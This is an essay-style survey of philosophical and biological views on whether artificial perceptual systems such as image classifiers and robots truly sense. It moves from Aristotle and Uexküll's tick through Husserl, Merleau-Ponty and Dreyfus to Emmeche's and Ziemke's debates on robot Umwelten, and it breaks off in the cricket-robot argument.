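# What sensing requires beyond receiving inputs in artificial perceptual systems

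## Receiving a signal and sensing something

Artificial perceptual systems are machines that take in physical signals such as light, sound or pressure and turn them into usable outputs such as a label, a line of text or the movement of a wheel. Examples include phones that find faces in photographs, speech recognisers, delivery robots and multimodal models that accept images and sound along with text. Engineers commonly say that such machines see and hear. Philosophers, biologists and roboticists disagree about whether they do, and about what a machine would need beyond an input for the word "sensing" to apply to it as it does to an animal. A related dispute is whether any machine has a sensory world of its own, meaning a part of the surroundings that exists for the machine and not only for the people who built it or use it.

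A thing registers a signal when the signal reliably changes it, as heat changes the mercury in a thermometer. Sensing is registering plus some further condition. Writers disagree about that condition, so a claim that a robot does or does not sense means little until the reader knows which condition the writer has in mind.

Aristotle raised this problem in *On the Soul*, where he defined a sense as the power to receive the form of a thing without its matter. He compared it to wax, which takes the shape of a signet ring but none of the metal. The comparison is incomplete, because wax does not perceive the ring. Aristotle recognised the difficulty in other cases. He denied that plants perceive, although they grow warmer or colder with the things that touch them. Air is the harder case. Something with a strong odour gives the surrounding air an odour, yet the air does not smell it. Aristotle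 therefore asks what smelling is besides being affected by an odour, and answers, in J. A. Smith's translation, that "smelling is an observing of the result produced".

This answer explains little, because "observing" already sounds like a kind of perceiving. Elsewhere in the book, he argues that the organ of touch sits at a midpoint between hot and cold and can therefore detect departures in either direction, whereas plants have no such midpoint. A thermostat set to 20 degrees has something like a midpoint too, which suggests that having one is not enough for sensing. He also points out that people can tell white from sweet, which neither sight nor taste could do alone. Both qualities have to be present to the same thing. Otherwise, he says, the difference would be just as apparent if one person tasted the sweet thing and another saw the white one.

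Scholars of Aristotle still disagree about how much of what sensing requires beyond receiving a signal is physical. Caston's *The Spirit and The Letter* traces the modern dispute to a 1974 footnote in which Richard Sorabji claimed that, for Aristotle, the sense organ literally takes on the quality it perceives. Myles Burnyeat argued against this reading from 1983 onwards. He held that perceiving as such involves no ordinary material change, only the perceiver becoming aware of the object. Johnstone's *Aristotle on Odour and Smell* (2012) tests both readings against Aristotle's account of smell and rejects both. In that account, the organ of smell starts out moist and an odour dries it. This is a material change, but not the one Sorabji's reading predicts, because the organ does not itself become smelly. The air between the object and the nose dries too. If Johnstone is right, the air and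 the nose undergo the same sort of change, so a full description of that change will not explain why the animal smells the object and the air does not.

### One signal through a machine

Aristotle's question applies at each stage of a digital camera connected to a neural network. A neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers using weights adjusted by training. When light from a dog reaches the camera's chip, it frees electrons in a grid of tiny wells. Circuits read the charge in each well as a voltage and convert it to a whole number, often between 0 and 255. In most cameras, each well sits under a red, green or blue filter and measures only that colour, so software estimates the other two from neighbouring wells.

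A vision transformer, a common type of image classifier, typically receives a picture of a dog as 224 by 224 points with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. It cuts the picture into 196 square patches of 16 by 16 points. It multiplies each patch's 768 numbers by a table of weights to produce a new list of numbers representing the patch, then adds a code for the patch's position. In each layer, it updates every patch's list by mixing in the lists of the other patches, in proportions that depend on what the lists contain. Finally, it computes a score for every available label and rescales the scores so that they are positive and add up to one. It outputs the label with the highest score, perhaps "golden retriever".

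If sensing starts at the chip, far too many things count as sensing. A curtain would qualify because sunlight changes it reliably, and so would Aristotle's air. Converting the signal to numbers adds a record, but a photograph in a drawer is a record too. Mixing patches looks more promising, though it cannot be enough by itself. It makes what the network does with one part of the picture depend on what is in the others, a little as white and sweet had to meet in one place. But the camera's colour software also mixes neighbouring wells, and few people would credit it with sensing.

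The label raises a different doubt. The network's output is a position in a list, and people wrote the names beside the positions. Shuffling the names would not change how the network runs. Whether the label is right also makes no difference to the network. During training, a program compared the outputs with the correct labels and adjusted the weights. In use, an ordinary classifier's weights are fixed, so a mistake about one dog does not change how it handles the next.

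Failing to find sensing at any single step in a machine is poor evidence that the machine senses nothing. No single step in an eye's response to light looks like sensing either: light changes a pigment molecule in the retina, the cell's voltage shifts, and nerve fibres carry pulses to the brain. Whether a system senses probably depends on how the steps are connected and what the whole system does with the result.

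### The tick and its Umwelt

In *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll (1934) took the whole animal as his unit of analysis. Everything an animal perceives makes up its perception world, everything it brings about makes up its effect world, and the two together form its Umwelt. The word is ordinary German for "environment", but Uexküll used it only for the part of the surroundings that exists for a given animal through what it can perceive and do.

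His example is a female tick that has mated and needs blood before she can lay her eggs. She has no eyes, but her light-sensitive skin guides her to the tip of a twig, where she hangs and waits. When a mammal passes underneath, the smell of butyric acid from its skin glands makes her let go. If she lands on the animal, the touch of its hair replaces the smell as the cue and sets her moving about. When she reaches a bare patch, the warmth of the skin makes her stop, bore in and drink.

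Smell triggers dropping, hair triggers moving about, and warmth triggers boring into the skin. Each pair of cue and act forms what Uexküll called a functional circle, in which the act changes the tick's situation, removing the old cue and supplying the next. Two details in the book's older English translation, *A Stroll Through the Worlds of Animals and Men*, show how few of the mammal's properties the tick responds to. A tick that falls on something cold has missed the mammal and has to climb back up. A tick that has pierced an artificial membrane will drink any liquid at the right temperature, so warmth starts the drinking whether or not the liquid is blood.

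The tick does not need to recognise a mammal at any point in the sequence. Ziemke and Sharkey (2001), in *A stroll through the worlds of robots and animals*, observe that the mammal need not exist for the tick as a single thing. It may exist only as three passing bearers of meaning. The mammal's body gives off hundreds of other stimuli that have no effect on the tick.

Uexküll's three-cue tick is best read as a simplified model of real ticks. In an interview, The Transmitter's *The secret sensory world of ticks*, the neuroscientist Carola Städele lists four senses for which ticks certainly have receptors: smell, touch, heat and taste, which Uexküll had denied them. Carbon dioxide from a host's breath did not make the ticks in her laboratory walk or climb. They sat and waved their forelegs, and she concludes that the gas prompts them to look for other cues. In *The black-legged tick Ixodes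 scapularis detects CO2 without the Haller's organ*, Städele (2024) found that ticks can detect the gas without this foreleg organ, which researchers regard as their main sensory tool. According to *Ticks home in on body heat*, two of the most common ticks in the United States hunt actively as well as lying in ambush. These findings are compatible with the idea of a functional circle, but not with a sequence in which each cue triggers one act, since carbon dioxide seems to change how the tick responds to other cues.

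An Umwelt is the world as a creature experiences it. Emmeche (2001), in *Does a robot have an Umwelt?*, distinguishes it from the habitat, which is the creature's surroundings as a scientist describes them, and from the niche, which is the species' role in its ecosystem. A tick and a songbird on the same branch share a habitat, but their Umwelten have very little in common. Uexküll added that the surroundings from which the scientist picks out the tick's Umwelt are themselves only the human Umwelt. On Emmeche's account, the mind is broader than the Umwelt, because much of what happens in the mind, in people for instance, never becomes part of the Umwelt.

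The meaning of that last phrase is disputed. Emmeche defines the Umwelt as something experienced. He argues that describing how an organism detects and processes light leaves out its experience of the light, which is just as real. Uexküll was more reserved in practice. He declined to ask how butyric acid smells to the tick and recorded only that it serves her as a cue because it is biologically significant. With this approach, one can describe the tick's circles in full without any opinion about what it is like to be a tick, which also makes a mathematical definition of the Umwelt conceivable.

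### What registering might lack

Most proposals about what sensing requires beyond receiving a signal concern organisation, anticipation or relevance. Organisation means structuring stimuli into figures, objects and stable properties that no single stimulus contains. When a dog stands behind a picket fence, for example, the eye receives separate strips of brown, but the person sees one dog. Anticipation means expecting how the input will change with time or with one's own movement. Someone walking along the fence expects more of the dog to come into view. Relevance means that a stimulus affects how things go for the system itself, not just for its designer or user.

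The tick shows that a signal can be relevant to an animal without being organised into an object. Warmth matters greatly to her, since without a meal she leaves no offspring. But she never combines her three cues into a single object, the mammal, and nothing in the account requires her to expect hair when she lets go of the twig. A theorist who thinks relevance is essential to sensing will say that she senses, while one who insists on organised objects should hesitate to say so.

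Four simpler or more familiar systems divide opinion in the same way.

| System | What it registers | Organisation | Anticipation | Relevance to the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Room temperature against a set value | None | None in a simple model | None; a cold room is the householder's problem |
| Robot lawnmower | Bumps, a boundary wire, battery charge | Little, unless it builds a map | Little in simple models | Disputed; low charge sends it to its dock, but a flat battery does no lasting harm |
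| Image classifier | The numbers in a picture | Disputed; it combines patches | None required for a still picture | None in ordinary use |
| Bacterium | Concentrations of chemicals | Little | Disputed; it compares the present with a few seconds ago | Food keeps it alive |

The bacterium *E. coli* swims in roughly straight runs and occasionally tumbles into a new direction. It tumbles less often when the concentration of a nutrient has risen over the last few seconds, so it drifts towards the source. The lawnmower has a similar loop, in which bumping into a tree makes it turn, and turning changes what it will bump into next. Uexküll evidently did not think such a loop was enough for an Umwelt. He would have denied the lawnmower one because, as Ziemke and Sharkey report, he held that machines merely act on their designers' plans.

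The classifier and the bacterium are the hardest pair to rank. The classifier may distinguish a thousand kinds of object, while the bacterium distinguishes a modest number of chemicals. The classifier probably ranks well above the bacterium in organisation, but it ranks far below it in relevance. No single scale of "more" or "less" sensing will therefore order them to everyone's satisfaction.

### Discrimination, meaning and experience

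Arguments about machine sensing often confuse three questions that need separate answers. The first is whether a system discriminates, that is, responds differently to different stimuli, as the thermostat does. The second is whether those discriminations mean anything to the system, that is, whether they bear on its own activity and fate. On Uexküll's account they do for the tick, but it is hard to see how they could for the thermostat. The third is whether the system has conscious experience, so that there is something it is like for it to detect warmth or light.

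Evidence that a system discriminates between inputs does not establish that its discriminations mean anything to it, and evidence of meaning does not establish experience. A classifier's high accuracy on test pictures shows only that it discriminates. Conversely, even if no computer is conscious, a robot's discriminations could still mean something to it, unless meaning requires experience. Emmeche's definition of the Umwelt links meaning to experience. Uexküll's method lets an investigator study what is significant to a tick without addressing the tick's experience. This is a considerable practical advantage when studying machines, because there is no agreed test for whether they have experiences.

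The evidence bears on these questions unevenly. Philosophical and biological arguments can establish what a requirement means and why anyone should accept it, but they cannot show that a particular machine meets it. Mathematical definitions make a requirement checkable, but they may not capture what its proponents meant. Experiments on people and animals show what sensing depends on in them, which may not be what it depends on elsewhere. Building a robot can prove that a given mechanism is enough for a given behaviour. Measurements on trained models provide evidence about discrimination, organisation and anticipation. Observing machines in use, especially when they fail, shows which differences they respond to and which they do not. All of this is at best indirect evidence about conscious experience.

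## Phenomenological arguments that perception is organised and anticipates

Phenomenology describes how things appear to a perceiver, before any attempt to explain why they appear that way. The philosopher Edmund Husserl founded it in Germany around 1900. A phenomenologist describing a cup might report that it stands out from the table, that the table seems to continue underneath it, and that the cup seems to have a back although only the front is in view. The first observation is an example of organisation, and the last is an example of anticipation. Phenomenologists argue that perception has both features from the start, and some critics of artificial intelligence have built on this to argue that machines do not perceive.

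In *Phenomenology of Perception*, Merleau-Ponty (1945) argued that describing experience should come before explaining it scientifically. He compared science's relation to experience with a map's relation to the countryside. The symbol for a forest means something only to people who already know what a forest is. Physics and physiology are the work of people who perceive, so a theory of perception that starts from light waves and receptors takes for granted some of what it should explain.

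### The constancy hypothesis

Many early psychologists assumed that each stimulus to a sense organ produces its own fixed sensation, whatever else is present. On this view, a receptor picks up the signal, a nerve carries it, and a station in the brain records it. Wolfgang Köhler, a Gestalt psychologist, attacked this assumption, known as the constancy hypothesis, in 1913. The Gestalt psychologists, a mainly German group, held that people perceive organised wholes and not sums of separate sensations. Despite the similar name, perceptual constancy is evidence against the constancy hypothesis. For example, a white cup looks white in sun and in shade, although the amount of light it sends to the eye differs greatly.

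Merleau-Ponty adopted the Gestalt psychologists' counterexamples. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look different because the short strokes at their ends point inwards on one and outwards on the other. Some sounds seem lower in pitch as they get louder. A red surface looks evenly red, although sensitivity to colour varies so much across the retina that parts of the surface ought to look orange or colourless.

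Defenders of the hypothesis replied that the predicted sensations do occur, but people overlook or misjudge them. After all, a person can learn to see the Müller-Lyer lines as equal. Merleau-Ponty answered that the untrained look was just as much a case of seeing as the trained one. Staring at the lines in isolation may produce a new perception rather than reveal one that was already there.

The argument runs as follows:

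1. If the constancy hypothesis is true, what a person senses at a point depends only on the stimulation at that point.
2. What people report at a point often changes with the surroundings while the stimulation there stays the same.
3. The hypothesis can survive these cases only by adding sensations that nobody notices and judgements that nobody is aware of making.
4. Nothing apart from the hypothesis itself gives a reason to believe in these additions.
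5. Therefore, perception is not built out of fixed sensations.

In a footnote, Merleau-Ponty conceded that counterexamples could never completely refute the hypothesis, since its defenders can always add another unnoticed sensation. He rejected it because it hides what it should explain. Some of his physiology is outdated. He doubted that colour blindness shows that people have specific systems for seeing red and green, but biologists now trace the common forms to missing or altered pigments in the retina's cone cells. This does not rescue the hypothesis, because the colour a person sees at a point still depends on the light around it.

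### A patch on a ground

Merleau-Ponty argued that even the simplest perception has structure. He imagined a white patch on a uniform background. The edge belongs to the patch and not to the background, although it touches both, and the background seems to continue beneath the patch. Neither feature is an additional spot of colour. He added that sensing the patch point by point would still involve structure, because a point is visible only as a small figure on a background of its own.

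The Danish psychologist Edgar Rubin had already studied figure and ground in experiments. Calì (2022) recounts in *Philosophical, Experimental and Synthetic Phenomenology* that Rubin varied what people saw so that a contour switched from bounding one region to bounding its neighbour, and figure and ground changed places. His best-known drawing looks like a vase at one moment and two facing profiles at the next. The ink stays the same, so a list of the stimulation at each point cannot capture the difference.

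Merleau-Ponty argued against the older view that such groupings arise when people notice that some sensations are alike or close together and learn to associate them. He described walking along a beach towards a stranded ship whose masts blended into the forest behind. He felt that the scene was about to change, and then suddenly saw the masts as part of the ship. He picked out the similarities that justified the new grouping only afterwards. If this description is right, noticing the similarities cannot have produced the grouping, though some process he was unaware of may have responded to them.

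Merleau-Ponty also made the much stronger claim that figure on ground is "the very definition of the phenomenon of perception". A Ganzfeld, an evenly lit field with no edges, is a difficult case for this claim. People looking into one typically report a fog of light. They see no figure, yet it would be strange to say that they sense nothing. Merleau-Ponty mentioned the grey that surrounds a person with closed eyes as a hint of what pure sensation might be. His definition suits the perception of things better than sensing in general.

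The argument against fixed sensations does not apply to a vision transformer. Its first step fits the constancy hypothesis, since the same image patch in the same position always yields the same list of numbers, but its later mixing of patches does not. The network also groups without a separate step for detecting similarities, so the example of the ship on the beach does not count against it. Tests of grouping in networks are needed to determine whether this mixing produces figures with their own edges and grounds that continue behind them.

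### Walking round a cup

Husserl asked what allows a person to take a series of changing views as views of one thing. Zahavi, in *Husserl's Phenomenology*, traces Husserl's answer to *Thing and Space*, a lecture course of 1907. The views must pass into one another without a break, because similarity alone is not enough. The front of one sheet of paper may perfectly match the back of another. Husserl thought that a perceiver can be aware of this continuity only through what he called kinaesthetic experience, an awareness of the position and movement of one's own body that usually stays in the background. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Edmund Husserl* describes it as the ability to move freely rather than the observation of movement, so a person sitting still also has it.

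Suppose a woman sits facing a white cup with a chip in the front of its rim and its handle hidden at the back. If she walks round to the right, the chip will slide left out of view, and more of the far side will appear at the right-hand edge. If she lifts the cup, the base will show. She may not know what pattern is on the back, but she expects the surface to curve round and close. If the cup turns out to have been sawn in half for a shop display, she will be surprised, even though she never put that expectation into words. Once she is on the far side, the front is hidden, and she expects the chip to reappear if she walks back.

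Husserl used the term "horizon" for the sides of an object that a perceiver expects but does not yet see. Each expectation has the form "if I move this way, this will appear". His 1905 lectures on time concern how one moment of experience connects with the next. Someone listening to a melody still holds on to the note that has just ended (retention) and already anticipates the next (protention). Otherwise she would hear separate notes rather than a melody. In the same way, someone walking round a cup retains the last view as an earlier view of the same cup, and without this she would have only a series of unconnected views.

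Put as an argument, the account looks like this:

1. A solid object never shows all its sides at once.
2. People nevertheless see whole objects and not loose fronts.
3. The unseen sides can belong to what a person sees only as what would appear if she moved in certain ways.
4. Expectations of this form require a perceiver that can move and has some awareness of its own movement.
5. Therefore, only such a perceiver can see solid objects.

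The argument depends mostly on the claim that unseen sides are present only through expected movement, and even phenomenologists disagree about that claim. Matherne, in *Merleau-Ponty on Style as the Key to Perceptual Presence and Constancy*, argues that Merleau-Ponty explained the presence of hidden features by an object's style, roughly the characteristic way its features fit together. She thinks Alva Noë, whose account centres on the perceiver's activity, overlooks this.

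Experiments on amodal completion raise a different difficulty. Amodal completion is seeing a partly covered shape as continuing behind whatever covers it, like the dog behind the picket fence. Calì reports that the psychologist Gaetano Kanizsa took it to show a sharp difference between perceiving and other mental activities. An experimenter can make the completion disappear by altering the pattern and bring it back by undoing the change, whatever the observers remember, know or expect to see. People may therefore perceive more than is in view without expecting anything in the ordinary sense. Husserl could answer that the expectations he describes are not beliefs and that knowledge need not affect them. That answer protects his account but makes the expectations harder to detect.

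Machines that learn from data can meet some of Husserl's requirements. An image classifier outputs "cup" twice whether it receives the front and back of one cup or the front of one cup and the back of a matching one, so its output cannot settle Husserl's question about the sheets of paper. A program that follows an object through a video has the unbroken transition he required. But if the background is plain, it may receive the same pictures when the cup turns as when the camera circles the cup, and its input then doesn't show which of them moved. A robot that records its own movements together with the resulting pictures can learn expectations of the "if I move thus" kind. Husserl's premises are therefore a serious obstacle for the classifier but a much smaller one for the robot, unless his "awareness" of movement means conscious awareness.

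### Dreyfus and the regress of relevance

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus did the most to develop phenomenological criticisms of artificial intelligence. He taught at MIT in the 1960s, when researchers there were building symbolic AI, programs that work on explicitly stated facts and rules. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (Dreyfus, 2007), he recalls that Marvin Minsky, the head of the laboratory, expected a few million stored facts to give a program common sense. Dreyfus thought the program would also have to pick out which facts mattered at a given moment, and that this would be harder than storing them.

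Minsky proposed to organise the facts in frames, which are descriptions of typical situations together with what normally matters in them. A frame for a birthday party might list guests, presents and cake. But a program has to recognise that it is at a party before it can use the party frame. A cake and a pile of wrapped boxes could also be a shop window. The argument is then:

1. A program acts sensibly only if it picks out the facts that are relevant.
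2. Which facts are relevant depends on the situation.
3. A program that relies on frames can recognise the situation only by using a further frame, and it needs yet another to tell when that one applies.
4. Therefore, such a program never settles what is relevant, unless its programmers limit the possible situations in advance.

According to Dreyfus, programmers built "micro-worlds", artificial settings in which only a handful of features could matter, but nobody managed to extend the technique to everyday life.

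The regress arises only if the program must use one frame to choose another. A trained network has no list of situations to consult, and its response to the cake depends directly on the shop sign or the paper hats elsewhere in the picture. The chain of rules stops at the network's weights, much as it may stop at acquired skills in people. This weakens the argument as an objection to networks, but what is relevant still depends on the situation, and a network trained mostly on pictures of parties may well misread the shop window.

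Dreyfus drew on Merleau-Ponty to argue that what people learn changes how things look to them, rather than being stored as facts to look up later. Someone who has lived in a city for years sees the way home where a newcomer sees a row of similar streets. As the newcomer's skill grows, the streets look different to her and call for finer responses, which lead to further learning. Merleau-Ponty called this loop the intentional arc. He also described a tendency to move towards the best hold on a situation, which Dreyfus called maximal grip. For example, someone reading the maker's mark under a cup tilts it to the light and brings it closer until the letters are clear, guided by a feeling that the distance is wrong rather than by working out the right one.

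By this standard, even systems built by researchers who had given up symbolic AI fell short. Rodney Brooks's mobile robots kept checking their sensors instead of using an internal model of their surroundings. Dreyfus considered this an important advance, but compared the robots to ants because they responded only to fixed features. Phil Agre and David Chapman's program Pengi played a video game in which penguins kick blocks of ice. It treated a block as something to kick rather than as an object with properties, which Dreyfus thought was close to how people deal with tools. But it chose each kick by a fixed rule and learned nothing from the result.

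An ordinary classifier fails the same standard because its weights are fixed. A multimodal model is a less clear case. It can adjust to pictures and corrections from earlier in the same session, but without some form of stored memory the adjustment ends with the session. Uexküll's tick, which responds to a few fixed cues, may fail too. This is a problem for anyone who wants to make the intentional arc a condition of sensing, though not for Dreyfus, who was asking about human intelligence.

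Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, apply these ideas to current methods. They object that supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples that people have labelled, relies on data the system did not gather itself. In an example they take from Goddu and colleagues, a video model may correctly predict that a traffic light will turn from green to yellow to red. If the light breaks, they argue, the model has no other way to deal with it, whereas a system that learned by acting could investigate or intervene. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from the results of its own actions, is closer to what they want, although they do not claim that it matches human experience.

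Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, so the preference is unsurprising. The traffic light is also a thought experiment, not a test of any particular model. Recorded video includes broken lights and the drivers and police officers dealing with them, so a model could learn something about interventions by watching other people intervene. But it cannot get a record of what happened when it acted itself by watching. Rafiee and Sutton call this a difference in kind, though for a given task it may turn out to be a difference in how much the model gets wrong.

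### From description to requirement

All these arguments start from human experience. They support conclusions about machines only if we add the premise that anything without the same structure does not sense.

One way to argue that perception must be organised is to define it that way, as Merleau-Ponty did with figure and ground. A machine without figures then fails to perceive in his sense, but an engineer can reply that it senses in some other sense, and the dispute becomes one about words. Another way is to generalise from known perceivers. Merleau-Ponty noted that even apes and hens respond to relations between stimuli rather than to absolute values. But a pattern found in vertebrates is weak evidence about machines, and the tick, which responds to three separate cues, already seems to be an exception.

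Husserl's argument is stronger because it gives a reason why no perceiver of any kind could do without anticipation. An object shows only one side at a time, so a perceiver can experience it as a whole only by somehow taking account of the other sides. But this reason applies only to solid objects in space. A tick on a mammal's skin, for example, needs to detect warmth without perceiving a warm object that has a far side. The argument therefore supports anticipation as a condition for perceiving objects, but gives little reason to require it for sensing in general.

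A more basic objection is that a description of experience does not show what mechanism produces it. Each human retina has a blind spot with no receptors, yet people do not see a hole in the table, so an unbroken appearance does not require an unbroken row of receptors. Similarly, seeing a whole cup does not show whether the brain stores a model of the back, predicts the next view or does something else. Merleau-Ponty warned against what psychologists called the experience error, which is reading the properties of things into one's experience of them. Reading the properties of experience into the mechanism that produces it would be a similar mistake.

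Sebastian Gardner argues that Merleau-Ponty's work on perception belongs to transcendental philosophy, which asks what must be the case for there to be experience of a world at all. He does not read it as a theory of the kind psychologists test. On this reading, it is unfair to complain that Merleau-Ponty supplied no mechanism, and risky to take design requirements for robots from him.

### Synthetic phenomenology

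One possible reply comes from synthetic phenomenology, a research programme that aims to design artificial agents to which the world appears in some way, and to describe how it appears to them. J. Scott Jordan introduced the name at a workshop in Munich in 1998, by analogy with synthetic biology. Calì defends a version in which phenomenology studies the order among appearances and sets aside their private feel, much as geometry studies relations that no particular drawing captures.

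He takes the main argument from the psychologist Karl Duncker. Suppose one person sees three greys as getting darker from a to b to c, while another sees only which grey is next to which. The second person could never see that c is darker than a, because a and c are not neighbours. A difference in the structure of what two people see will therefore affect which comparisons they can make. If so, a researcher can describe that structure without settling what mechanism produces it, and then look for the same structure in a machine.

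Ron Chrisley and Joel Parthemore tried something like this with Aibo, Sony's robot dog. As Calì describes their program, SEER-3, the robot stands still and turns its head to scan a room, storing an expectation of what its camera would pick up for each head movement. The program then draws a map for human observers, placing each expected colour at the position that matches the head turn needed to look straight at it. The map is in effect a table of Husserl's "if I move thus, this will appear". It covers only head turns from one spot, so it includes the parts of the room off to the side but not the back of a cup.

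Igor Aleksander and Helen Morton proposed a fuller design, with separate modules for perception, action, memory and emotion. The action module labels each view with the eye movement that leads to it, and the memory module supplies views the agent is likely to encounter next. They call a system synthetically phenomenological if it contains machinery that represents what the world and the system within it seem like from the system's point of view. "Seem like" raises the same difficulty as Aristotle's "observing", because it assumes what the definition was meant to explain. SEER-3's map can accurately represent what the robot has stored and expects even if the robot experiences nothing.

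Chrisley and Parthemore were aware of this gap and distinguished machines that only behave as if they had experiences from machines that have them. According to Calì, a machine that behaves like a living perceiver has experiences only if the processes producing its behaviour are equivalent to the perceiver's in how they order appearances. This weakens the reply to the objection about mechanisms. If a machine's inner processes determine whether it has experiences, a description of how things appear cannot establish whether it has them, however precisely it describes the order of appearances.

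Phenomenology can still help correct a design. Calì argues that Aleksander and Morton should not use memory in place of perception, because amodal completion does not depend on memory. He would also replace the theory behind SEER-3, which holds that seeing consists in mastering how movement changes sensory input. In his view, movement and appearances change together in an orderly way, but movement does not determine what appears. He proposes testing people and machines with the same controlled changes to see whether they respond alike. With the dog behind the fence, a researcher could shift the strips of brown until people stop seeing one dog, and check whether the machine stops treating the strips as one object at the same point.

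## Biological and enactive arguments that a stimulus must matter to the system

A machine could pass the test Calì proposes, losing sight of the dog behind the fence just when people do, even if nothing was at stake for the machine. Some biologists and philosophers think machines lack such a stake, and that to sense a stimulus, a system must register it and the stimulus must matter to the system. Most of these philosophers hold an enactive account, on which perceiving is part of how an agent interacts with its surroundings, not the building of an inner picture.

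### The watch and the newt

Uexküll thought machines and organisms are formed in different ways. A watchmaker first makes the springs, wheels and hands, then fits them to a centrepiece. A newt starts as a single cell and develops into an embryo, which grows buds that become its organs. Uexküll called the watch's construction centripetal, because the parts move in towards a centre, and the newt's centrifugal.

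Ziemke and Sharkey describe other differences Uexküll saw between machines and organisms. He summed up the contrast by saying that machines act according to plans, while organisms are acting plans. A machine follows rules that people built into it, and only people can change them. An organism contains its own rule and living material it can use to repair itself. An animal's response to a stimulus also depends on its past, and Uexküll thought that only something that grows could acquire such a history.

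These differences need not go together. Suppose chemists assemble a living cell from separately made molecules. The cell would be built from parts, like the watch, but would then feed and repair itself, like the newt. Its origin would be an odd reason to deny that sugar matters to it. Growing from a centre therefore seems less important than having a rule of one's own.

Uexküll's main opponent was the biologist Jacques Loeb, who explained animal movement as a forced response to light, gravity or chemicals. When the inventor John Hays Hammond Jr. built a machine that steered towards light, Loeb took it as support for his theory. Uexküll accepted that the tick has reflexes, each with its own physical or chemical trigger, but claimed that its parts also form a single subject, which perceives and acts. Hammond's machine could not settle that dispute, because it showed only that a mechanism is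 enough to produce the behaviour, which Uexküll could accept.

### Emmeche's two arguments

Emmeche sets out the case for a robot Umwelt as follows:

1. An Umwelt, in the sense of an experienced world, requires only a certain kind of loop between sensors and motors, the kind Uexküll called a functional circle.
2. Even simple robots have such a loop.
3. Therefore, robots have an Umwelt, and there is something it is like to be one.

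His example for the second premise is Elmer, a motorised tortoise that the physiologist W. Grey Walter built around 1950. It had one light sensor and one touch switch, and it returned to its lit hutch to recharge when its batteries ran low.

The opposing argument accepts that robots have the loop but denies that it is enough:

1. A robot has a feedback loop that runs from its sensors to its motors and back.
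2. An Umwelt is an experienced world because the organism is already an active subject, and not because of the loop.
3. Only living things are active subjects of this kind.
4. Therefore, robots have no Umwelt.

A defender of robots will object that the second and third premises are circular, because they attribute a hidden capacity to organisms without any way of checking whether a machine has it too. Emmeche concedes that this is fair in a sense, but replies that the demand for an outwardly observable test is itself an assumption, which traditions such as phenomenology do not share. He adds that the first argument would also imply, absurdly in his view, that the governor on a steam engine has an experienced world, since it uses a feedback loop to cut the supply of steam when the flywheel turns too fast.

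The governor is a good reason to doubt that having a loop is enough for sensing, but it gives no reason to think that sensing requires life. Someone who thinks robots can sense could instead require a more elaborate loop, such as one that learns.

Emmeche also asks how anyone could know that a robot has an Umwelt, since only the one who has an Umwelt can access it directly. People face the same problem with dogs and solve it with two arguments. A dog resembles a person in its body and behaviour, so by analogy it probably has experiences too. Dogs and people also share an ancestor, and their brains developed from the same organ in that ancestor. Emmeche argues that neither argument works for robots, because people are not machines and robots share no ancestors with us. We therefore cannot infer from these arguments that a robot has an Umwelt, however well it behaves.

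Emmeche's argument leaves open whether robots have an Umwelt, because a robot could have one even if we aren't entitled to infer it. Many defenders of robots also reject the claim that people are not machines, and resemblance comes in degrees anyway. An octopus's large brain evolved separately from ours, from an ancestor with at most a very simple one, yet its behaviour persuades many people that it has experiences. If behaviour can be such strong evidence for an octopus, Emmeche needs a further reason why it should be no evidence at all for a robot.

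One such reason might be what robots are made of. Emmeche believes that the sign processes inside a cell can run only in its particular molecules, unlike a program, which can run on many kinds of computer. He therefore doubts that a device could have feelings, although he allows that one with enough of an animal's organic flexibility might. He also treats a nervous system as necessary for an Umwelt, so a bacterium would not have one. He reports the view of Thure von Uexküll, Jakob's son, that single-celled creatures have only a simpler circle of self-movement.

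Emmeche also suggested that only a system with an experienced world could move as gracefully as the higher animals do, though he called this "not yet proven and maybe in principle unverifiable". In 2001, he could point out that no robot came close to catching a ball the way people do. Google DeepMind reported in 2024 that a robot arm had won 13 of 29 table tennis matches against people. Table tennis is one narrow skill, so the result does not refute him. But to maintain his claim as robots improve, he will have to either grant that they have experience or keep raising the standard for graceful movement.

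### What adaptive robots share with organisms

Ziemke and Sharkey agree with Emmeche about present robots, but they first argue that Uexküll's contrast no longer fits these robots. Engineers can now let a robot's controller, usually a neural network, change through learning or artificial evolution. In artificial evolution, a program tests many controllers, copies the best with small random changes and repeats this over many generations. Robots whose controllers can change in these ways have three properties that Uexküll attributed only to organisms.

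Some robots have a history that shapes their responses. In one of Ziemke's experiments, a small wheeled robot had to approach objects inside a circle and avoid identical objects outside it. It could detect the boundary line only while crossing it, so its sensors never showed which side it was on. The controller learned to change its responses after each crossing, so the robot approached or avoided the same object depending on which side of the line it was on.

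Artificial systems can also use signs in ways that nobody designed. Phil Husbands and colleagues evolved controllers for a camera-equipped robot that had to approach a white paper triangle on a wall and avoid rectangles. Evolution also determined which parts of the camera image the controller used. Many of the successful controllers relied on just two pixels, and the solutions went against the researchers' intuitions about the task.

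Some controllers begin as a single network that divides the task among its parts as it adapts, rather than as modules that an engineer writes and joins. Researchers have evolved bodies and controllers together in simulation.

*On the epigenesis of meaning in robots and organisms* (Ziemke, 2002) reports further similarities that the semiotician Winfried Nöth lists between robots and organisms. Each detects only part of its surroundings and responds selectively to what it detects. Both have organs or modules for perceiving and acting, and both can represent their Umwelt internally. Nöth nevertheless concludes that a machine never has its ultimate goal within itself, because an engineer designed it and a user switches it on and off.

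The designers of the triangle robot did not choose the two pixels, so in one respect the distinction it draws is its own. But they did decide that triangles were good and rectangles bad, and the robot would have been no worse off if they had decided the opposite.

### The cricket's song

A male cricket sings, and a female who is ready to mate walks towards him. Henrik Lund, Barbara Webb and John Hallam built a robot that also follows the song. An observer might describe both as finding the singer, but Ziemke and Sharkey point out that nobody thinks the robot does it in order to mate. They borrow Uexküll's term "life-task" for what the robot lacks. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

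1. A signal means something to a system only if responding to it serves a task of the system's own.
2. A task is the system's own only if success and failure do not depend on an observer's judgement.
3. Following the song serves the cricket's life-task whether or not anybody is watching.
4. A robot's designers set its task and judge the results.
5. Therefore, the song means something to the cricket and nothing to the robot.

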